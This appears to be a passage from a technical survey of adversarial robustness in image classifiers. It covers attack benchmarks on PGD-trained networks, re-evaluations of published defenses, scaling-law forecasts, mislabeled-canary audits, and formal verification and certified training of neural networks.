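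With a limit of 12,000 passes per image, the new test was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the standard L2 budget, and it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. At the standard L∞ budgets, it was at least as strong on only 5 of the 13, although the average difference was 0.2 points. Two different sets of attacks thus give nearly the same accuracy on average for L∞, the norm in which most of these defenses were trained. However, Scionis and colleagues warn that the new test cannot fairly evaluate defenses that mask gradients, because all its attacks use them. For such defenses it is less reliable than AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

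AI agents might be able to study a defense and design an attack for it, which Tramèr and colleagues thought required a person. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on published defenses and on simpler ones written in the style of homework exercises. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the published defenses. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the published defenses. These results reflect the models of March 2025.

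## What repeated attacks found on adversarially trained image classifiers

The accuracy of a fixed network under attack can only fall as attacks improve. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues released two PGD-trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, as targets for open contests. Both have stayed public and unchanged, so the results of later attacks on them show how far early tests overstated their robustness.

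### The CIFAR-10 challenge network

The CIFAR-10 contest began in July 2017 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and, as on MNIST, secret weights. The best transfer attack on the leaderboard, which the organizers had entered as a reference, reduced the network's accuracy from 87.14% on unaltered test images to 63.39%. In December 2017 the organizers released the weights, which let attackers use the network's own gradients.

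| Year | White-box attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FGSM | 55.55% |
| 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, 1 run | 47.04% |
| 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| 2020 | PGD with diversified starts | 44.00% |

The strongest attack fooled the network on 304 more of the 10,000 test images than the first PGD test did. Restarting the same PGD attack accounts for 183 of them. The results of the last three attacks differ by at most four images, and RobustBench still listed the network's robust accuracy as 44.04% in April 2026.

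*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduced the attack in the last row. Random starting points differ in their pixels but produce nearly the same logits, so restarts tend to repeat one another. The method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each logit, takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and starts PGD from the result. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, this increased the average distance between the logits of two starting points from 0.38 to 6.41. With 20 restarts and equal computation, it lowered the challenge network's accuracy 1.6 points further than ordinary random starts did.

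The attack needed about 3,000 gradients per image to reach 44.00%, while MultiTargeted had used 180,000 to reach 44.03%. If gradient attacks could have found many more errors, a search sixty times as efficient should have found more than a handful of them. The plateau is therefore probably due more to the network than to how long the attackers searched.

But nearly all these attacks use gradients, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it offers a partial check. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy was 44.28% under AutoAttack's targeted gradient attack and 44.04% under all four of its attacks together, so Square Attack fooled the network on at most 24 images that the targeted attack missed.

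The conjecture that PGD finds nearly the worst change to an image has held up well on this network. A short PGD test with ten restarts measured an accuracy within about 1.2 points of the lowest anyone has reported. The protection is modest, since attackers can fool the network on about half of the images it normally classifies correctly.

### The MNIST challenge network

The MNIST contest drew more entries. While the weights were secret, the best transfer attack used a second neural network to generate the changes and left accuracy at 92.76%. White-box attacks then lowered it slowly over four years, according to the leaderboard of the *mnist challenge*, which closed in May 2022:

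| Date | White-box attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| February 2020 | PGD with diversified starts | 88.13% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

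After the 50-restart test of 2017, attackers found errors on another 162 images. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.50%. One of its components, a random search method called Square Attack, reduced accuracy to 88.56% alone in a single run. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD each left accuracy at 90.57%, although the targeted version computes 900 gradients per image. Square Attack therefore caused errors on 201 more images than either gradient attack.

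The same thing happened on other MNIST networks. Croce and Hein tested nine, and on eight of them Square Attack lowered accuracy more than every gradient attack, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. On the ninth, both kinds of attack reduced accuracy to zero.

These results count against the expectation that an attacker without gradients must be weaker. They do not strictly contradict the conjecture about first-order attacks, because gradient attacks eventually caught up, though only with far more computation. Well-tuned PGD lowered accuracy to 88.21% using 1.8 million gradients per image, and PGD with diversified starts lowered it to 88.13% using a million. Many of these images evidently had harmful changes that PGD could reach only from rare starting points. The hidden peaks described earlier are therefore a real problem on MNIST, although at ordinary levels of effort they affect only about two images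 in a hundred.

It is less clear why MNIST should differ from CIFAR-10. The flat loss that Li and colleagues found around MNIST images would hinder an attack that follows gradients but not one that tries large random patches. The MNIST perturbation budget is also nearly ten times as large, which gives a gradient search more room to end at a point that doesn't fool the classifier.

### Forty-nine published defenses

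Unlike the two challenge networks, most defenses had been tested only by their designers until Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, using the designers' own networks where they could get them. Accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 networks, and more than 30 points below for 8. It was lower than the published figure for every network but one. That network's designers had already run PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than theirs.

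Of the 13 networks with large drops, six ended with an accuracy of about 1% or less. Five others were trained with variants of adversarial training and kept some robustness. The table compares those five with networks trained with standard PGD training and with TRADES. All are CIFAR-10 networks tested at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the middle columns give the results of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks.

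| Training | Clean | Published | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.5% | 57.2% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
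| Bilateral, first network | 92.8% | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 29.4% |
| Bilateral, second network | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |

PGD training and TRADES each lost about three points of accuracy, while the five variants lost 23 to 40. The larger drops appeared only when the attack maximized something other than the cross-entropy loss. An improved PGD attack that kept the cross-entropy loss gave almost the same accuracy as the published tests, and sometimes a higher one, so careless use of PGD does not explain the difference.

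Croce and Hein's other tests roughly separate the effect of changing the loss from the effect of targeting specific classes. Replacing cross-entropy with their DLR loss lowered accuracy on the five variants by 8 to 33 points. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it by another 7 to 12 points. On the PGD-trained network, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was already within half a point of accuracy under the targeted attack.

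The variants' training methods suggest an explanation. Feature scattering chooses its training changes by their effect on the network's internal features, without using the labels, and bilateral adversarial training alters the labels as well as the images. The min-max objective requires finding the change that raises the ordinary loss most, but neither method searches for it. The networks apparently learned to resist changes in the directions that lower the probability of the correct class fastest near the image, but remained vulnerable to other changes that lead to particular wrong classes. A cross-entropy attack tends to follow the directions the networks resist, whereas a targeted attack tries each of the nine wrong classes separately.

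Square Attack succeeded on more images than the cross-entropy attack did against feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and the second bilateral network. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, so comparing the two attacks would have raised suspicion about these defenses.

Under AutoAttack, the five variants still classified 27% to 37% of images correctly, whereas an ordinary network gets almost none right. Compared with the PGD-trained network, their clean accuracy was three to six points higher but their robust accuracy was lower. The published figures had suggested that both improved. Adversarial interpolation and the second bilateral network had the two highest published robust accuracies among 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, but they ranked 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack.

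*Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the field and presents a testing tool, cites later work showing that TRADES can also mask gradients under certain training settings. The survey's TRADES network shows little sign of this, since its accuracy was only about two points higher under the cross-entropy attack than under AutoAttack, but other networks trained with TRADES need to be tested separately.

Published figures were even less reliable for defenses that add random components to a network. Croce and Hein tested such defenses in nine settings, and in seven the accuracy fell by more than 10 points. One defense, ME-Net, removes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Combined with adversarial training, it had a published accuracy of 52.8%, which AutoAttack reduced to 26.3% on 1,000 test images, well below what plain PGD training achieves.

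### The best networks since then

The 2017 network's low score is no longer typical. The table lists some of the leading entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for an L∞ budget of 8/255 as of April 2026, with their years of publication.

| Year | Additional training data | Clean accuracy | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
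| 2020 | Extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Extra images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The ordinary network in the same ranking has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, so the leading network is only about one point less accurate on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading network with TRADES and a ten-step PGD attack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The basic method is the same as in 2017, so most of the gain over the 2017 network comes from more data, larger networks and better training.

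A network outside the ranking has done slightly better. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. Most other leading CIFAR-10 networks are WideResNets, which pass small filters across the image. RobustBench did not list the new network in April 2026, so its AutoAttack figure comes from the designers' own test.

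The synthetic images also made a large difference in their experiments. A smaller version of the transformer, trained only on the original 50,000 images, had 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With the same number of passes and a mixture that was 90% synthetic, this rose to 73.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Longer training also helped the large transformer, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000.

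Robustness remains much lower on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking had 75.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.67% under AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues' large transformer reached 82.45% and 44.07%. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the top RobustBench model's robust accuracy to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. On a smaller network, it succeeded on six more images than AutoAttack. These differences are tiny even though AutoAttack targets only nine of the 99 wrong classes.

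On ImageNet, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255. Croce and Hein tested a 2019 adversarially trained ImageNet network on 1,000 images. It correctly classified 63.4% of them clean and 27.6% under AutoAttack, almost six points below its published figure. Wu and colleagues note that transformers, which need a lot of data, have since taken the top places in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking.

All these networks have had less scrutiny than the original challenge networks. For the CIFAR-10 leader, the lowest known accuracy under attack comes from AutoAttack. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.04 points of the lowest by any attack, so a large error seems unlikely for a network trained in a similar way. On MNIST, the difference was half a point.

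### Can more computation close the gap?

The steady rise in the rankings raises the question of whether larger networks and more images could eventually bring robust accuracy close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict this from a series of smaller training runs. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

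$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the experiments determine the other values. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

The synthetic images came in seven levels of quality, measured by how closely their statistics matched those of real images. Poor images raised both B and E, so adding more of them helped less and left a higher final loss. According to the law, the best way to use ten times as much computation with good images is to train a network about three times as large on about three times as many images.

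The equation implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. So Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same amount of training computation on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and its AutoAttack accuracy was about one percentage point higher, at 71.59%. Their leading network used more computation than any before it, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

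When extrapolated, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their best network.

An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong. Two versions of the equation gave similar limits, which is reassuring, but both assume that the loss follows a smooth power law far outside the measured range. The experiments covered one type of network and one training method, and a better method could have a different limit. The success of vision transformers doesn't test the forecast, because 75% is still far below the predicted ceiling. It is more certain that, in the near term, each further point of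 robust accuracy will take much more computation with these methods.

### Altered images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself caused part of the remaining loss in accuracy. If a change within the 8/255 budget makes a horse look like something else to people too, a network that gives the same label people would is marked wrong.

Researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their leading network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the clean versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images, and at least 21% lower for each person.

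An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class that the network had chosen. The others showed nothing clearly recognizable.

| Images counted | Leading network | Estimated average for people |
|---|---|---|
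| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The estimates for people assume that people would have correctly classified all 7,371 altered images that the network got right. The images were also designed to fool the network, so the estimates do not measure how well people would classify images with changes optimized to fool people.

Invalid images account for about 28% of the network's failures. The other 72% are ordinary errors, because people can still recognize the original subject in the altered image. The study therefore raises the estimate of the network's robustness by nearly six points, but most of the gap between the network and people remains.

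An attack on this network can change about 7% of the test images enough, within the standard budget, that their original labels are no longer correct. To get a perfect score, a network would have to keep its original answers on these images despite changes that people can see, which is not a desirable form of robustness. The share may grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that adversarial examples fool people more often when they are generated from a robust network.

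The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both. The agreement is suggestive, but the ceiling comes from extending a curve fitted to many networks, while the human estimate comes from the failures of a single network that scored 74%. The human estimate is also uncertain because it relies on only three raters, all from the research team. The evidence that some of the altered images mislead people is much stronger than the evidence for the exact share.

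### Deliberately mislabeled training images

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it can hide inputs with very little protection. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to create such inputs, called canaries, by deliberately giving training images wrong labels. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records in the training data to see how much a model reveals about them.

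To choose the canaries, Jung and Szyller first trained a reference network on the correct labels. For each training image, they took the difference m between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit of any wrong class, and computed

$$s = m - \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x m \rVert_1$$

This score estimates the smallest difference an attacker could reach within the budget if the network were linear. They selected the 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest scores (1% of the training set) and relabeled each one as its highest-scoring wrong class. They then trained a new network on the changed dataset with normal PGD training.

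The new network learned the wrong label for 337 of the 500 canaries. Jung and Szyller attacked these 337 using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 to make the network predict their true labels, and succeeded on 91.10%. When they attacked ordinary test images, the network lost only 36.82% of its correct answers. A budget of 4/255 was enough to restore the true label for 61.13% of the 337 canaries.

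The two attacks do different things. An ordinary attack changes a correct answer that thousands of similar training images support, whereas the attack on a canary changes a wrong answer that those images contradict. If a network has learned what cats look like from thousands of images but has memorized one cat as a dog, the region around that image where it answers "dog" is probably small. A small change to the image is then enough to leave the region, and a successful attack produces the right answer.

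The selection also matters, since the canaries were images that already lay close to a decision boundary. An additional experiment with TRADES suggests that this does not fully explain the gap. Jung and Szyller chose canaries and wrong labels at random. The network learned only 17.6% of the wrong labels, but the attack reversed 52.27% of those, compared with a success rate of 38.78% on ordinary images. This gap is smaller than with the selected canaries and is based on only 88 images.

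The results for different training methods need similar care, because the recovery rate counts only canaries whose wrong label the network had learned:

| Training | Attack success, ordinary images | Wrong labels learned | Reversed, of those learned | Reversed, of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

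MART is a version of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. TRADES protects unusual training images much better than PGD training does by the measure in the fourth column. But networks trained with TRADES also learned almost every wrong label, including many that PGD-trained networks did not learn. The last column covers all 500 canaries, and by that measure TRADES and PGD training are nearly equal.

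The audit does not show that the usual robust accuracy figures are wrong for ordinary inputs. The network trained with canaries had 51.31% robust accuracy on the test set under 20-step PGD, slightly more than the 49.43% of a network trained without them. Jung and Szyller make no claim about the average input.

The audit shows that adversarial training can fail on its own training data. The program attacked every canary throughout training and trained the network to keep the assigned label on each altered version. Small changes still flipped the network's answer on most of the canaries whose labels it had learned. Real datasets also contain mislabeled and unusual images, and a network may be just as vulnerable on those. Planted examples cannot show how common such images are.

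## What mathematical proofs show about adversarially trained networks

A failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed. A program called a verifier can answer this by analyzing all allowed changes to an input at once. Given enough time, it either proves that none of them causes an error or finds one that does. Researchers have obtained exact answers this way for small PGD-trained networks, but not for large ones.

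### How a verifier checks every change

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the problem as a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The perturbation budget supplies an upper and a lower limit for each pixel. The weighted sums inside the network are already linear, so only the ReLU units need special treatment. If a unit's input x can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output y satisfies

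$$y \ge x, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le x - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

The variable a records whether the unit is on. If a is 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0. If a is 1, the first and fourth force y to equal x. A last constraint requires some wrong class to have a higher logit than the correct one. Any solution to all the constraints is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the image is safe.

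Consider a network with two classes, two ReLU units and a single input number, which an attacker may change by an amount δ between −0.3 and 0.3. Suppose that the correct class leads the other class by

$$0.1 + \text{ReLU}(\delta + 0.1) - \text{ReLU}(\delta - 0.1)$$

Each unit can be on or off, which gives four combinations to check:

| First unit | Second unit | Values of δ | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
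| Off | Off | −0.3 to −0.1 | 0.1 |
| On | Off | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| On | On | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Off | On | None | – |

The lead is always positive, so this input is safe. If the constant in the formula were −0.05 instead of 0.1, the network would still classify the unaltered input correctly, but the solver would return a change that causes a misclassification, such as δ = −0.2. PGD could miss this change because the lead is constant when δ is above 0.1. In that region, the gradient is zero, so the third of random starts that land there would never move.

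Large networks have too many combinations to check one by one, so verifiers also use quicker calculations that give a lower limit on the lead. Interval arithmetic works out the range of each unit separately and ignores how their values are related. In the example, the first unit's output is between 0 and 0.4 and the second's is between 0 and 0.2, so the lead is at least 0.1 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.1. This limit is negative, so the proof fails even though the input is safe. A linear relaxation, which lets *a* take any value from 0 to 1, gives a positive limit of 0.03, so the proof succeeds.

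Tjeng and colleagues use both methods before the exact search. If the limits show that a unit stays on or off for every perturbation within the budget, the solver does not need to consider both states. The limits can also rule out wrong classes whose logits never come close to the highest.

A verifier that runs out of time leaves some images undecided. Suppose it proves 800 of 1,000 test images safe, the network misclassifies 150 in their original or an altered form, and 50 remain undecided. Verified accuracy is then 80%, robust accuracy is 85%, and the true figure lies between them.

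A proof of robustness is also a stronger claim about each image. Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample within the stated limits refutes it, whereas a robust accuracy of, say, 90% allows for failures.

### Exact distances in a very small network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier to test whether PGD training moves adversarial examples farther away. They trained two versions of an MNIST network, one normally and one with PGD. The network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. For each of 10 test images, they looked for the smallest L∞ change that would make the network give each of the nine wrong answers, giving 90 cases per network.

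Each search began with an adversarial example from Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, which tries to make the change to the input as small as possible. If the attack found a change of 0.20, for example, the researchers could use the verifier to check whether any change of up to 0.10 would also fool the network. If the verifier proved that none would, the smallest change that worked would be between 0.10 and 0.20, and the researchers would test 0.15 next. The search stopped when the remaining range was narrower than 0.001.

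The verifier finished 38 cases for the ordinary network and 81 for the PGD-trained one. Both networks had exact answers in 35 cases.

| Mean L∞ change | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the gradient attack, 35 shared cases | 0.042 | 0.180 |
| Smallest possible, 35 shared cases | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| Smallest known, all 90 cases | 0.061 | 0.203 |

In the 35 shared cases, PGD training raised the mean smallest change needed to fool the network by a factor of 4.2. The verifier ruled out all smaller changes, up to the search's precision, so this gain holds against any future attack, not just those that existed at the time.

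In 7 of the 35 cases, the PGD-trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one, and the smallest change that fooled it was 12.8% smaller on average. The average factor may be somewhat high for the full set, because the verifier tended to finish the ordinary network's cases where the smallest change was small. Across all 90 cases the ratio is only about 3.3, though this is approximate because it uses the best known change wherever the verifier ran out of time.

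The gradient attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average for both networks. If PGD training had only hidden adversarial examples from gradient attacks, the attack should have done worse on the PGD-trained network than on the other. Carlini and colleagues took the small gap as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are close to the best possible.

But in many cases the smallest change that fooled the network was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. For an image of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target digit. Following the gradient had taken the attack away from the nearest adversarial example and toward a worse local optimum. Gradient descent found the nearest example when the researchers first moved the image slightly toward it, but random starting points did not help much. Trained networks can have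 adversarial examples that random restarts rarely reach, at least when the attack searches for the smallest change.

The proof covers 35 combinations of image and target digit on a network with 72 hidden neurons. It does not show that this network is robust at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, and the mean smallest change of 0.165 suggests that it is not. It also does not cover larger networks, which could behave differently. At the time, the verifier could handle only a few hundred neurons. Carlini and colleagues argued that a defense that fails on a large problem would probably fail on a small one, so a small test can expose a bad defense. Success on a small problem is weaker evidence, because adversarial examples can go undetected in more ways in a larger network.

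### PGD compared with the exact answer

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many errors PGD misses across the whole MNIST test set. They gave their solver 20 minutes per image and tested networks trained in several ways. The networks in the last four rows below were trained to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on PGD examples. Each was trained for the budget shown.

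| Training | ReLU units | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 400 | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| PGD training | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| Upper limit | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Upper limit | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Upper limit | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Upper limit | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

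For the first network, the solver reached a definite answer on all 10,000 test images. PGD had overstated robust accuracy by 0.71 points, or 71 images. No attack within the budget can reduce accuracy on this test set below 90.26%. This is "real" robustness in the strict sense, but only for a small network, a third of the usual budget and a fixed set of images.

The solver left some images undecided for the second network. PGD overstated its robust accuracy by at least 0.11 points and at most 3.11.

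PGD did worse at larger budgets, missing errors on almost 10% of the test images at 0.4. A small error at 0.1 may therefore not stay small at 0.3, the budget of the public MNIST challenge. These networks were not PGD-trained, so PGD may miss a different share of errors on a PGD-trained network at the same budgets.

The images that PGD missed were mostly those whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit of the budget. Only a small part of the allowed region around these images is harmful, so fewer starting points lead to an error. Tjeng and colleagues noted that this suggests a way to make a network falsely appear robust, by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget.

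### Why large PGD-trained networks resist verification

The number of units matters less than how many can switch on or off within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same design and a budget of 0.1:

| Average per image | PGD training | Training on an upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Units that might switch, of 4,804 | 546 | 121 |
| Wrong classes ruled out early, of 9 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
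| Solving time | 136 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

A much larger CIFAR-10 network, also trained on an upper limit, had 107,496 units, but only about 1,900 of them might switch on or off. The solver ran out of time on 0.31% of its test images.

PGD training doesn't reward the network for keeping units in one state or for making the range of possible outputs easy to calculate. Quick proof methods also lose precision at every layer, because each layer starts from the overly wide ranges of the one before. In a deep network, the final ranges can become too wide to prove anything, and too many combinations of unit states remain for an exact search.

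Carlini and colleagues found that the PGD-trained version of their tiny network was easier to verify than the ordinary version, but they could not explain why. This does not conflict with the table, which compares PGD training with training a network to be verifiable.

Even with faster verifiers, PGD-trained networks take a long time to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks with networks of the same seven-layer design trained for verification. For this reason, the verifier checked only the first 500 test images, with up to 10 minutes for each.

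| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD training | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | For verification | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | PGD training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | For verification | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the verifier could not prove the PGD-trained network safe on any of the 500 images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 42%. On Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of only 1/255, a PGD-trained network reached a verified accuracy of 17.4%.

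A low verified accuracy may be due more to the proof method than to the network. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested an MNIST network trained using interval arithmetic. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, interval arithmetic proved 89.32% of the network's answers safe. Two methods based on linear relaxation, usually more precise, proved only 34.74% and 2.23%. The true figure must be at least 89.32%, so using only the weakest of the three methods would have underestimated it by at least 87 points.

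Tjeng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they edited a network with 500 units, setting to zero the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second. Verified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, while the share of images on which the solver found no error fell slightly, from 85.64% to 84.97%. The edit made the network much easier to analyze but not noticeably more robust.

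The zero for PGD training at 8/255 is therefore not evidence that the network is weak or that it is robust. For large networks, the claim of robustness still depends on tests with attacks.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training makes proof part of the training process. PGD gives a lower limit on the worst loss an allowed change can cause, while a verifier's quick methods give an upper limit:

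$$L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}$$

Lowering the left side may leave the middle high, as happens in catastrophic overfitting, but lowering the right side forces the middle down as well. The usual way to calculate the right side is interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. IBP takes about twice as much computation as running the network normally, whereas methods based on linear relaxation can make training hundreds of times slower.

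Interval limits are loose for most networks, but Gowal (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, showed that a network can adapt during training until they become tight. The limits are so loose at first that training can fail, so researchers usually start with a tiny budget and increase it gradually. Zhang and colleagues made the process more stable with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the final result. The gap between proof and attack is very small for networks trained this way:

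| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

Only 64 of the 10,000 MNIST images and 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images remain undecided, so AutoAttack came within 0.64 points of the true robust accuracy on MNIST and 0.40 points on CIFAR-10. This is direct evidence that its results can be accurate, although these networks may be easier to attack effectively than PGD-trained ones. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench.

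On MNIST, the CROWN-IBP network, which was produced by certified training, is more robust than the PGD-trained challenge network. Attacks have already lowered the challenge network's accuracy to 88.00%, whereas the CROWN-IBP network's accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32% under any attack. The two networks have almost the same clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the CROWN-IBP network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. The 2017 PGD-trained network is far more accurate on those images. Its accuracy under attack is 44.04%, but nobody has proved that it is more robust than the CROWN-IBP network.

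Certified training reduces accuracy partly because it penalizes networks for errors that no allowed perturbation can cause. In the two-unit example, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.1 on the lead, which was never below 0.1. Training on that bound would keep changing a network that was already safe. Larger budgets widen the intervals, and keeping them narrow takes away more of the network's ability to tell classes apart.

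Researchers can trade some verified accuracy for clean accuracy by adding the ordinary loss on clean images. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, a network trained only on the upper limit had 46.0% clean and 33.1% verified accuracy. Another, trained with half the weight on the clean loss by the end, had 54.5% clean but 30.5% verified accuracy.

Newer methods bring adversarial training back into the process. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes a weighted average of the two limits:

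$$\alpha\, L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{PGD}}$$

The method is close to PGD training when α is small and close to IBP when α is large. Another method, SABR, calculates intervals over only a small part of the allowed region, around an adversarial example that PGD found. The training loss is then no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to check the trained network.

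De Palma also used a PGD-trained network as a teacher. The new network was trained on a mixture of PGD and interval bounds, with an extra loss term that pulled its internal features toward the teacher's. The table gives averages over six training runs, with verification on the full test sets.

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
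| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

De Palma reports that these are the best results for certified training of ReLU networks. A teacher trained without adversarial examples gave worse results, so PGD training evidently produced features that also help a network whose robustness a verifier can confirm.

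Verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen only about two points above Zhang and colleagues' best result of 2019, although clean accuracy is nine points higher. The best PGD-trained network is 73.71% accurate under attack at 8/255, more than twice the verified figure. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at this perturbation size. 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that their outputs can change no faster than their inputs, do better.

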